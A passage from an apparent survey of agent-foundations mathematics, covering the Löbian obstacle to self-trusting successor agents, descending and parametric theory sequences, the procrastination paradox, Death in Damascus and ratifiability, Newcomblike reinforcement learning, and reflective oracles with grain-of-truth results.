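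Fallenstein and Soares use formal proofs to model abstract reasoning because a theorem about all actions is a clear example of such reasoning, and they knew of no better formal model. They don't expect real agents to rely entirely on formal proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

The old program has to prove that installing the new one meets the goal. It can try to do so as follows, where □ means "provable in T":

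1. The new program performs an action b only if it has proved b → G. The old program can read this off the new program's text.
2. So whatever action b the new program performs, □(b → G) is true.
3. The old program needs to conclude that the goal is met, so it needs b → G itself, without the box.
4. To get from step 2 to step 3, it needs T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that the new program might perform.
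5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions for which it already proves b → G.

The attempt fails at step 4, where the old program must establish that T is sound (that everything T proves is true), at least for sentences of the form b → G. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent's inability to establish this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle.

If T proved the sentence in step 4 for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove b → G for every action, including "open all the gates at once". The new program's rule would then allow any action. So the old program can have this general trust only if the rule excludes no actions.

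The same difficulty arises between two agents that exist side by side. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes an agent M that may perform an action only after proving a certain sentence A₀. A second agent, M′, uses the same theory and has already proved A₀. M knows this but cannot infer that A₀ is true. Apparently the best it can do is get the proof from M′ and check it line by line. Weaver points out that the proof of A₀ might be astronomically long even if there is a short proof that such a proof exists.

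An exception to the rule could avoid the problem by letting the agent build any successor that has the same rule and the same theory. The agent would then preserve its design without having shown that doing so serves its goal, and it would build the successor just as readily if the theory were unsound. The exception would also prevent it from ever adopting a better logic. This limitation may be acceptable to a designer who is content to keep the top level of the agent's reasoning fixed and improve everything else.

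### Theories that get weaker

No consistent theory of this kind proves its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

An agent that uses T₃ can prove that whatever a T₂ agent proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₂. The T₂ agent can approve one that uses T₁, and the T₁ agent can approve one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent cannot approve any successor that uses T₀ or a stronger theory, except by checking each of the successor's possible actions.

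Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand handovers instead of three. An agent can also use a theory that combines all the numbered theories and is stronger than each of them. It can then approve a successor that uses any Tₙ, but it has to pick a particular n, which limits the remaining handovers to a finite number. Continuing the numbering through the infinite ordinals still allows only finitely many handovers, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

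This is an odd result for an agent trying to improve itself, since each new version has a weaker theory than the last. An infinite sequence in which each theory Tₙ proves that the next theory, Tₙ₊₁, is sound would keep the agent from running out of theories. The most direct way to define such a sequence is to let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. This definition is circular, since it describes each theory in terms of a later one, but Gödel's methods for constructing self-referential sentences make it legitimate.

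Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Stiennon gives a short proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, crediting it to Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. If all the theories are inconsistent, then Tₙ₊₁ proves every sentence, so the axioms of Tₙ imply every sentence, and Tₙ is inconsistent too. A sequence of inconsistent theories therefore fits the definition. Stiennon uses Löb's theorem to show that any two sequences that fit the definition prove exactly the same sentences, so no sequence that fits it can contain a consistent theory.

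A more careful definition in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper yields an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. But the theories are not sound themselves, because they prove some false statements about the whole numbers.

### The button that nobody presses

The procrastination paradox shows how an agent that trusts its successors can fail without contradicting itself. An agent that runs forever has to press a button at least once, on any day it likes. On day n it reasons in the theory Tₙ, which proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. The agent would rather not press the button today if someone will press it later, so it waits if it can prove that someone will, and otherwise it presses the button.

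On day 1, the agent thinks about tomorrow:

1. Tomorrow I will either press the button or wait.
2. If I press it, the button is pressed after today.
3. If I wait, I will have proved in T₂ that the button is pressed on some day after tomorrow.
4. T₂ is sound, so in that case the button really is pressed after tomorrow.
5. Either way, the button is pressed after today, so I can wait.

On day 2, the agent makes the same argument about day 3, and so on. It waits every day and never presses the button. Each day's conclusion is false, although every step follows from the agent's axioms.

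No observation exposes the mistake, because on any given day an unpressed button is compatible with someone pressing it later. The theories can therefore be consistent, but they have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, someone presses the button, but on a day that comes after every ordinary day.

The defect is general. If each theory in an infinite sequence proves that the next is sound, and arithmetic can describe the sequence, then none of the theories is sound. Arithmetic can describe any sequence that a computer program could follow, so an agent can't obtain unlimited trust of this kind by finding a cleverer sequence.

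A deadline removes the paradox, which arises only when an agent can put off a task indefinitely. If the agent must press the button by day 100, it cannot expect anyone to press it after that, so it presses the button on day 100. On each earlier day, it correctly expects the button to be pressed later.

### Trust for goals of the form "never"

The sequence that Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes gives up some trust to regain soundness. Each theory proves only that the next is consistent. The construction, which Fallenstein developed with Paul Christiano, uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than Peano arithmetic:

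Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

Assume that ZFC is consistent. Then no number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular n by calculation. So each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove it for all n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent. It therefore can't prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. If it could, a Löbian argument would show that the theories are inconsistent.

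Fallenstein then shows that the theories are consistent:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing, so Tₙ is just Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on up to T₀. ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent.
2. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
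3. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify the contradiction by calculation, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, so is T₀. The later theories are consistent too. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could verify this, which would contradict its proof that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The inconsistency would pass back up the sequence to T₀.

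The theories are also sound, because the only axiom that each adds to Peano arithmetic is true.

Consistency is enough for the program at the dam. Suppose the world is computable, so that a finite calculation can check whether the reservoir overflows in a given hour. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that the reservoir never overflows, and it did overflow, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove the overflow by calculation and would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that any such claim is true if Tₙ₊₁ proves it. These claims, called Π₁ sentences, state that every number has some property that a calculation can check, so a single counterexample refutes them. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world".

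Fallenstein's method doesn't cover goals like "press the button at some point", because an agent that doesn't press it on a given day could still press it later. The method therefore avoids the procrastination paradox, but an agent can't use it to approve successors for such goals.

The theories still get weaker, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. However, a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of its strength, can fall only finitely many times. From some point onwards, every theory has the same ordinal. An agent that starts there can have any number of successors with about the same mathematical strength.

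A 2-consistent theory is consistent and also free of some kinds of false theorem. No computer program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether this limit also holds for sequences that a program could compute only with the help of a device that solves the halting problem. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) finds that whether a limit of this kind holds depends on the strength of the consistency property, how complex the sequence is and how one defines it. For an agent that is an ordinary program, the relevant sequences are those that a program can list, so the limit for 2-consistency applies.

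### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number that it does not specify. A simplified version shows how this works. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the following axiom for every formula φ:

If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that uses T can trust what its successor proves, but only after lowering the counter by one. At the dam, each program performs an action only if T proves that the reservoir will then not overflow during the next κ hours. Suppose the old program is considering a new one that would take over in an hour:

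1. The old program checks that the reservoir will not overflow in the coming hour.
2. Whatever the new program does when it takes over, it will have proved that the reservoir does not overflow during the κ hours after that.
3. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that the reservoir does not overflow during the κ − 1 hours after the new program takes over.
4. Adding the coming hour gives κ hours from now. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
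5. So installing the new program satisfies the old program's rule.

The new program can approve its own successor in the same way. A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ and can always approve another successor. Approving successors doesn't use up κ, so the process doesn't have to end with the counter reaching zero.

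The axioms of T are true for any value of κ. When κ is 0 they require nothing, so they hold. If they hold when κ is 5, then everything T proves about κ is true of 5, which is what the axioms require when κ is 6. The same step leads from each number to the next. Someone who follows this argument can conclude that the reservoir will not overflow in the next κ hours, whatever κ is, and so will never overflow.

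The agent itself cannot draw this conclusion, because in its own theory κ is one particular number, which might be 0. It approves successors based on a weaker claim than the goal its designers intended, and it always trusts a successor's theorems slightly less than its own. But this caution protects it from the procrastination paradox if its rule is to ensure that the button is pressed within κ days. To justify waiting, it would have to prove that the button will be pressed in time even if κ is 0, which would require pressing it today.

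Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that such technical methods only partly address the underlying puzzles. The post on transfinite parametric polymorphism described an attempt to extend the method by letting the counter take infinite ordinal values, but its author later found an error in the formalism.

### A limit on proof length does not help

All of this assumes that agents can search for proofs of any length. Real agents cannot, so Löb's theorem might seem to cause less trouble for them. Consider a successor that acts only on proofs of at most a thousand characters. Its predecessor could in principle list every string up to that length and check which are proofs. For each sentence φ, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "if φ has a proof of at most a thousand characters, then φ". If φ has such a proof, φ follows from it, and if φ has none, checking the list shows that the condition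 is false.

This method takes far more work than the successor's own search. A useful kind of trust would need one manageable argument that works for any limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that Löb's theorem also restricts arguments of this kind. The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a limit f(k) on proof length that increases with k. The notation □ᶠp(k) means "p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters". The theorem requires f to grow roughly faster than the logarithm of k, and the exact rate depends on how much longer proofs become when the theory describes them formally.

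If the theory proves □ᶠp(k) → p(k) for all sufficiently large k, then it proves p(k) itself for all sufficiently large k.

To apply this to successors, let k measure the successor's computing resources, and let p(k) be the statement that if a successor with those resources performs b, the goal is met. Suppose the predecessor proves that, for every k, such a successor's theorems about b are true. By Critch's theorem, the predecessor's theory then proves that b is safe for every large enough k. As in the unbounded case, the predecessor can trust successors in this general way only for actions that it can already prove safe.

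Limiting proof length therefore does not remove the obstacle by itself. An agent could still check everything up to a fixed limit, but this takes a lot of computation, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. Critch used the theorem to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate by proving things about each other.

### Accepting something less than a proof of safety

The remaining proposals change what counts as a sufficient reason to act. Weaver observes that such a change could easily deal with agent M's predicament. He extends Peano arithmetic with a predicate "assertible" for sentences that one may rightly assert, a broader notion than provability in a particular system. The extended system can establish that the sentences it proves are assertible, and an agent may act on sentences that it knows to be assertible. M can therefore act on A₀ once it knows that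 M′ has proved it.

Weaver proves that any system of this kind "effectively verifies its own soundness", provided that its arithmetical theorems are true. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the system cannot in general infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible. Whoever builds the agent has to believe that the arithmetical theorems are true, and the agent's own proofs cannot show this.

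*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the problem to belief in general. Many logical models of belief satisfy the three conditions behind Löb's theorem, with "the agent believes" in place of "the theory proves". One of these conditions, for example, is that the agent believes whatever the logic proves. If the agent can also form sentences that refer to its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to those beliefs. Many models also have an axiom that a rational agent never believes a contradiction (⊥), so believing ⊥ implies ⊥. Löb's theorem then yields ⊥, so the logic is inconsistent. Logics of knowledge have the same problem, because they have an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true.

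The paper finds this inconsistency in the logics S4, S5 and KD45, and in Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief. It concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for reflective agents. This does not make those models inconsistent in their usual applications, where agents cannot form the self-referential sentences. The paper also presents two logics, LSEDᴿ and LSEDˢ, that avoid the obstacle, and argues that they are still defensible descriptions of human-like knowledge and belief.

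Any such repair must drop or restrict part of the derivation. For example, if an agent no longer believes everything its logic proves, it may prove that an action is safe without being able to conclude that it believes the action is safe. A consistent logic of belief is useful for studying successors, but one still has to show that an agent using it would approve of an agent like itself.

A more direct approach keeps ordinary provability and requires the predecessor to prove less. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that an agent can prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety itself. He points to an online comment that made the same suggestion 13 years earlier. On his website, he describes the result as showing a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions.

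The dam example shows why this is easier. Suppose the old program installs the new one, which then performs some action b:

1. The new program performed b only because it had proved b → G, so □(b → G) is true.
2. The new program's action is the result of a calculation, which T can verify, so □b is true.
3. From a proof of b → G and a proof of b, one obtains a proof of G. So □G is true.

The old program can follow this argument without assuming that T is sound. It proves that if it installs the new program, there will be a proof that the reservoir never overflows. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to the step from □G to G. The old program does not need that step if its rule lets it act on □G.

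Someone outside the system who believes that T is sound can infer G from T's proof of □G. If T proves □G, then □G is true, so T proves G, and therefore G is true. For the same reason, an agent with a sound theory would not put off pressing the button forever under such a rule. If T proved each day that there is a proof that the button will be pressed, somebody would press it.

Repeated handovers complicate the argument. If the new program also acts on □G instead of G, the same reasoning lets the old program prove only □□G, which gives it a proof that there is a proof that there is a proof of G. T cannot remove the extra box, because Löb's theorem also restricts the step from □□G to □G. If the first program's rule used a fixed number of boxes, each successor would therefore have to use one fewer until none were left, as in the sequence from T₃ to T₀, unless some further argument let both programs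 use the same number.

All these agents demand certainty before they act. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve of successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

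## Choices that depend on predicting one's own choice

An agent that uses proofs to vet a successor is trying to avoid predicting particular actions. In some problems, though, an agent has to predict its own actions, because the value of each option depends on how likely the agent is to choose it.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example, Death in Damascus, in the 1970s. A woman in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she will die if she and Death are in the same city. Death has already decided where to wait, based on a reliable prediction of where she will be. If she expects to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer, but if she expects to flee, Damascus looks safer.

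### Where the two options balance

Suppose survival has utility 1 and the journey reduces utility by 0.1. Let q be the probability that she goes to Aleppo, and suppose Death waits there with the same probability. If she stays, she survives when Death is in Aleppo, so staying has expected utility q. If she goes, she survives when Death is in Damascus, so going has expected utility (1 − q) − 0.1 = 0.9 − q.

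| Probability q of going | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two options are equally good when q = 0.9 − q, so q = 0.45. At any other value of q, she has a reason to choose the option she considers less likely than it would be at this balance point. Causal decision theory values the options at q and 0.9 − q because Death has already picked his city. An evidential agent who thinks that Death is always right expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the cost of the journey.

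Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases in the 1980s. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that she has made it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who has settled on one box should expect to find the million there, but she would still gain 1,000 dollars by taking the other box as well. In Death in Damascus, neither a firm decision to stay nor a firm decision to go is ratifiable.

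Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process over time in which an agent repeatedly raises the probability of whichever act currently looks better. A deliberational equilibrium is a state of belief that this process leaves unchanged. Suppose that at each step the woman raises q by a tenth of how much better going looks than staying. Starting from 0.2, q moves to 0.25, then 0.29, then 0.322, and gradually approaches 0.45. If she raised q by the whole difference instead, it would alternate between 0.2 and 0.7 forever. So some ways of deliberating never reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

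Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce used deliberational equilibrium to defend causal decision theory against cases like this one. But an equilibrium is a state of belief, and the woman still has to be in one city or the other. Joyce answers that at equilibrium she may do either. An obvious objection is that once she sets out for Aleppo, she has good evidence that Death is there and wishes she had stayed.

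She could also use a random device that sends her to Aleppo with probability q. If Death can predict q but not the outcome of the device, her expected payoff is q(0.9 − q) + (1 − q)q = 1.9q − 2q². This reaches its maximum of 0.45125 at q = 0.475, compared with 0.45 at the equilibrium. But at q = 0.475, staying is worth 0.475 and going is worth 0.425, so the best policy is not ratifiable. Comparing the two acts at a fixed q leaves out the effect of q on where Death waits.

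### Whether a deliberating agent can predict her own act

So far q has been the woman's probability for something she is about to decide. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a deliberating agent cannot have such probabilities. They accepted that she can have probabilities for other people's acts and for her own past acts.

Many theorists define an agent's probability for an event as the highest price she would pay for a ticket that is worth 1 if the event happens. This works for rain, because buying a ticket doesn't affect the weather. According to one argument, it fails for her own choices, because buying a ticket can change what she chooses. Suppose she is choosing between coffee, which she values at 0.6, and tea, which she values at 0.5. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if she drinks tea. If the ticket's price is 0.8, she does better to buy it and drink tea, which is worth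 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 to her, than to drink coffee. She would pay up to 0.9 for this ticket, even if she had been almost sure that she would drink coffee. If she had been offered a coffee ticket instead, she would have paid up to 1. These two prices add up to 1.9, but the probabilities of two acts can't add up to more than 1 if she will do only one of them.

Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek rejected the conclusion. The tickets show that betting is a poor way to measure this probability, because the offer changes it, but she could still have had a probability before the offer. A friend who knows her habits can be 95 per cent confident that she will choose coffee, and she could use the same knowledge to predict her own choice.

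Levi and Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be useless, because an agent chooses by comparing the values of her acts, and the formula for an act's value does not contain the probability of that act. Death in Damascus is awkward for this view, since the value of each act depends on q. A defender can reply that the woman needs only a probability for where Death is waiting. But if her evidence about Death is that he predicts her well, it is hard to see how she could form that probability without considering what she is likely to do.

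Levi also argued that if an agent knows which option is best and is certain that she will choose rationally, she is certain that she won't take the others, and it is unclear in what sense they are still options. The five-and-ten problem raises a similar difficulty. Levi's argument is a good reason for a deliberating agent not to be certain of her act, but a much weaker reason for her not to give it a probability of 0.45.

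### Learners that value each act separately

A learning program can face the same problem without having any beliefs about itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) studies value-based learners, programs that learn to estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In the usual theory, rewards depend on the action and the current state of the environment. In the paper's environments, they also depend on the learner's policy, which may give each action a probability instead of picking one. In one example, a self-driving car may be safer on any given day if it drives carefully than if it drives aggressively, but if other drivers learn that it is always careful, they will cut in front of it.

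Their version of Newcomb's problem has these average rewards, where p is the probability that the learner takes one box:

- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 10p + 5

A learner that always takes one box gets 10, and one that always takes both gets 5. But at every value of p, taking both gets 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps trying both actions will eventually learn this, and if its policy settles, it will settle on always taking both, which gets 5.

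Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the probability that a learner takes an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, then it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. If it converged to a policy that regularly used an inferior action, accurate estimates would show that the action was inferior, and the learner would stop using it. To estimate the value of unused actions accurately, the learner has to keep exploring. Otherwise, it could settle on taking one box because it never finds out how much taking both would pay.

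A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions between states depend continuously on the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In one version of Death in Damascus, travel is free and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner, which is a common type, takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small and shrinking share of random exploration. It therefore almost always strongly favours one city, and its policy never converges.

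Softmax learners vary the probability of each action smoothly with its estimate, so they can settle on a mixture. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and this is also the best policy. In simulations with at least 20,000 runs per setting, softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. However, they cannot converge in another problem, which has three actions and whose only ratifiable policy is to use all three equally often. A learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again.

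The long-run frequencies of some learners' actions may never converge. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a loss scores −10 and the opponent plays each action with the same probability as the learner, ε-greedy learners kept switching between actions in longer and longer cycles. The researchers who ran the simulations believe that the frequencies never converge in this game, but they have not proved it.

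These failures come from assigning values to actions. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier work the learner usually assigned values to whole policies instead, and such a learner ends up with the best policy it considers.

### A program that asks about itself

The woman in Damascus could find the balance point because she had a simple formula for Death's behaviour. A program that faces other programs may have to work out their behaviour from their text. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's text. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. Perfect prediction would be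 contradictory anyway, because whichever player was going to lose would foresee this and switch.

A device that determines whether any ordinary program will halt can help a player predict those programs, but not programs that use the device, so it doesn't solve the problem.

A reflective oracle is a device for answering questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a probability p. For programs that always halt and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

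- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Each answer uses fresh randomness, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

Consider a program that queries an oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The program then outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if the oracle answers 0. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so 1 − x would be 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, so 1 − x would be 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore x must be 1/2. The rules allow the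 oracle to answer at random here because the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly the 1/2 named in the query.

### Why such an oracle exists

One program of this kind is easy to handle, but the oracle has to answer every question about every program consistently. Fallenstein and colleagues use an argument about an infinite table of guesses to prove that this is possible.

1. For each program M, the table contains a number v(M) between 0 and 1, a guess at the probability that M outputs 1. For each question (M, p), it contains a guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1.
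2. Correct the guesses about answers using the guesses about programs. The probability of answering 1 becomes 1 if v(M) is greater than p and 0 if it is less. If they are equal, it may be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Correct the guesses about programs by following each program for one step. If M halts, v(M) becomes 1 or 0 according to its output. If M performs an ordinary step, v(M) becomes the value of the program that remains to be run. If M flips a coin or consults the oracle, v(M) becomes the average of the values for the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
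4. A table is consistent if these rules allow it to stay as it is. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a consistent table.
5. In a consistent table, v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. If M always halts with an output of 0 or 1, these two probabilities are the same, so v(M) is exactly right and the oracle's answers follow the rules.

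The oracle must be free to choose any probability when v(M) equals p, because Kakutani's theorem requires that any average of two permitted corrections to a table also be permitted. If the oracle's answer had to jump straight from 0 to 1, there might be no consistent table, and there would be none for the program that reverses its own prediction.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1, even in a world that contains other agents of the same kind. The agent first scales its utilities to lie between 0 and 1. It then constructs a program E that simulates both acts and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the resulting utilities. E's overall probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and performs act 1 if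 the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no.

Death in Damascus now has an exact solution. Let act 1 be going to Aleppo, and suppose Death picks his city by running his own copy of the agent's program. If q were less than 0.45, going would be better, so the oracle would always answer 1 and q would be 1. If q were greater than 0.45, the oracle would always answer 0 and q would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q is exactly 0.45, and the agent randomises using the oracle's answers instead of a coin. The agent can also estimate q as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle about its own program. An idealised agent can therefore have a correct probability for a present act and still choose it. Levi and Spohn's point about betting still holds, because a side bet would change the agent's utilities and therefore q.

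If several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play. Suppose two players each get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing otherwise. With some oracles, both choose b. Each player predicts the other correctly, but their reasoning doesn't explain why they got the worse outcome.

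### Learning about agents as powerful as oneself

The players in these games know the rules and can consult the oracle about one another's programs, but most agents have to learn how others behave. A Bayesian agent can do this if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others are following. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if every player in an infinitely repeated game has such a prior and responds optimally to its beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

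It is hard to find a broad class of policies that gives every player a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is also in this class, so both players have a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may be a policy outside the class, and a player who expects a rational opponent has to consider that policy too. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers, as AIXI is.

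Leike and colleagues avoid this by taking all programs that can consult a particular reflective oracle. The class contains every computable policy, and it also contains the ideal learners themselves:

1. Some programs never produce an output, so their probabilities do not add up to 1. The oracle makes up the difference. An agent can ask about one value of p after another, halving the range each time, and treat the point where the answers change from 1 to 0 as the program's probability.
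2. A Bayesian agent predicts by averaging over all the programs, weighted by its current confidence in each. A program with access to the oracle can calculate this average, so the agent's own predictor belongs to the class.
3. The agent can compare the long-term values of two actions by asking the oracle, as before. So the policy that is best by its own lights also belongs to the class.

Each agent therefore gives positive probability to environments that contain other agents just as powerful as itself.

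Leike and colleagues also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of approximations that converges to the oracle's answers. There is no general way to tell how close the current approximation is. Their method assigns rough answers to the first few questions and runs the relevant programs for a few steps to check whether the answers break the rules. It then adds more questions, precision and running time, and backtracks whenever it can't extend the current answers without breaking a rule.

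A reflective oracle cannot, in general, be used to decide whether programs halt. If it could, a program with access to a limit-computable reflective oracle could calculate the oracle's answer to a question about the program's own behavior, then do the opposite. Unlike a program that asks the oracle directly, this one would act without randomness, so no answer would be correct.

### Why a grain of truth may not be enough

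An agent that has to learn the rules of the game as well as the other players' behaviour can get stuck in a poor strategy. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing which game it is. The agent that wins when the coins match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first agent wins two thirds of the time and could win every round by always playing heads. It doesn't try this because its prior makes it almost certain that any departure from its routine would lead to zero reward forever. The other agent has a similar prior. Both priors have a grain of truth, meaning that they give the true environment a nonzero probability, but neither agent ever gathers the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

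Thompson sampling solves this problem by adding exploration. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were true for a while before picking another. If every agent does this in a computable environment, then for any margin ε, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The agents still may not learn what would have happened in situations they never reach.

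In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) write that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to the original problem for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied, and they supply a proof. In these games the players know the rules and see each other's moves, and ordinary Bayesian agents come close to equilibrium without added exploration. The paper also extends the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs and shows that some of these oracles are limit-computable too.

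Earlier theorems had seemed to rule out such a result. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if the payoffs in a game like matching pennies are shifted by small random real numbers, rational players almost never find two actions exactly equal in value. They therefore don't randomise, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many policies and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued shifts. The oracle can also adjust the probabilities of programs that don't halt by enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the mathematical objection, but it also shows how heavily the result depends on the oracle.

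All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate people but more reasonable for a single agent that models both itself and its environment.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Catt, Hutter and others proposed one such agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It predicts its future actions as it would predict another agent's, rather than planning them, and chooses the current action that leads to the best results given those predictions. The 2023 work assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered, but did not construct a class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct one. In their formula, the agent predicts only the actions after the current one, so even Levi and Spohn could accept it.

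*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has beliefs about whole universes that include itself. The agent predicts both its own actions and what it will observe, and each can be evidence about the other. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy. It takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues defined would defect, because they use causal decision theory and treat the copy's move as fixed.

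The prior in this framework gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents take less text to describe than two unrelated ones, so the agent starts out expecting others to resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response given its beliefs about the universe, including how its behaviour correlates with that of others. They prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the agents have a grain of truth, and they again use reflective oracles to meet this condition.

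This approach uses evidential decision theory, so it has that theory's problems as well as its advantages. The share-trading agent that paid 100 million dollars for good news about a scandal also treated its own act as evidence. Having a more accurate model of oneself does not settle whether treating one's acts as evidence is a good way to choose.

These results assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a research fellowship report, Kusum (2026) considers what a predictor can learn when it has a good rule for only part of what happens. Suppose an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits of a sequence, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, the weighted average over programs that AIXI uses for prediction, can fail to learn this rule, but a rescaled version does learn it.

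With a reflective oracle, there is a short argument that the predictor succeeds:
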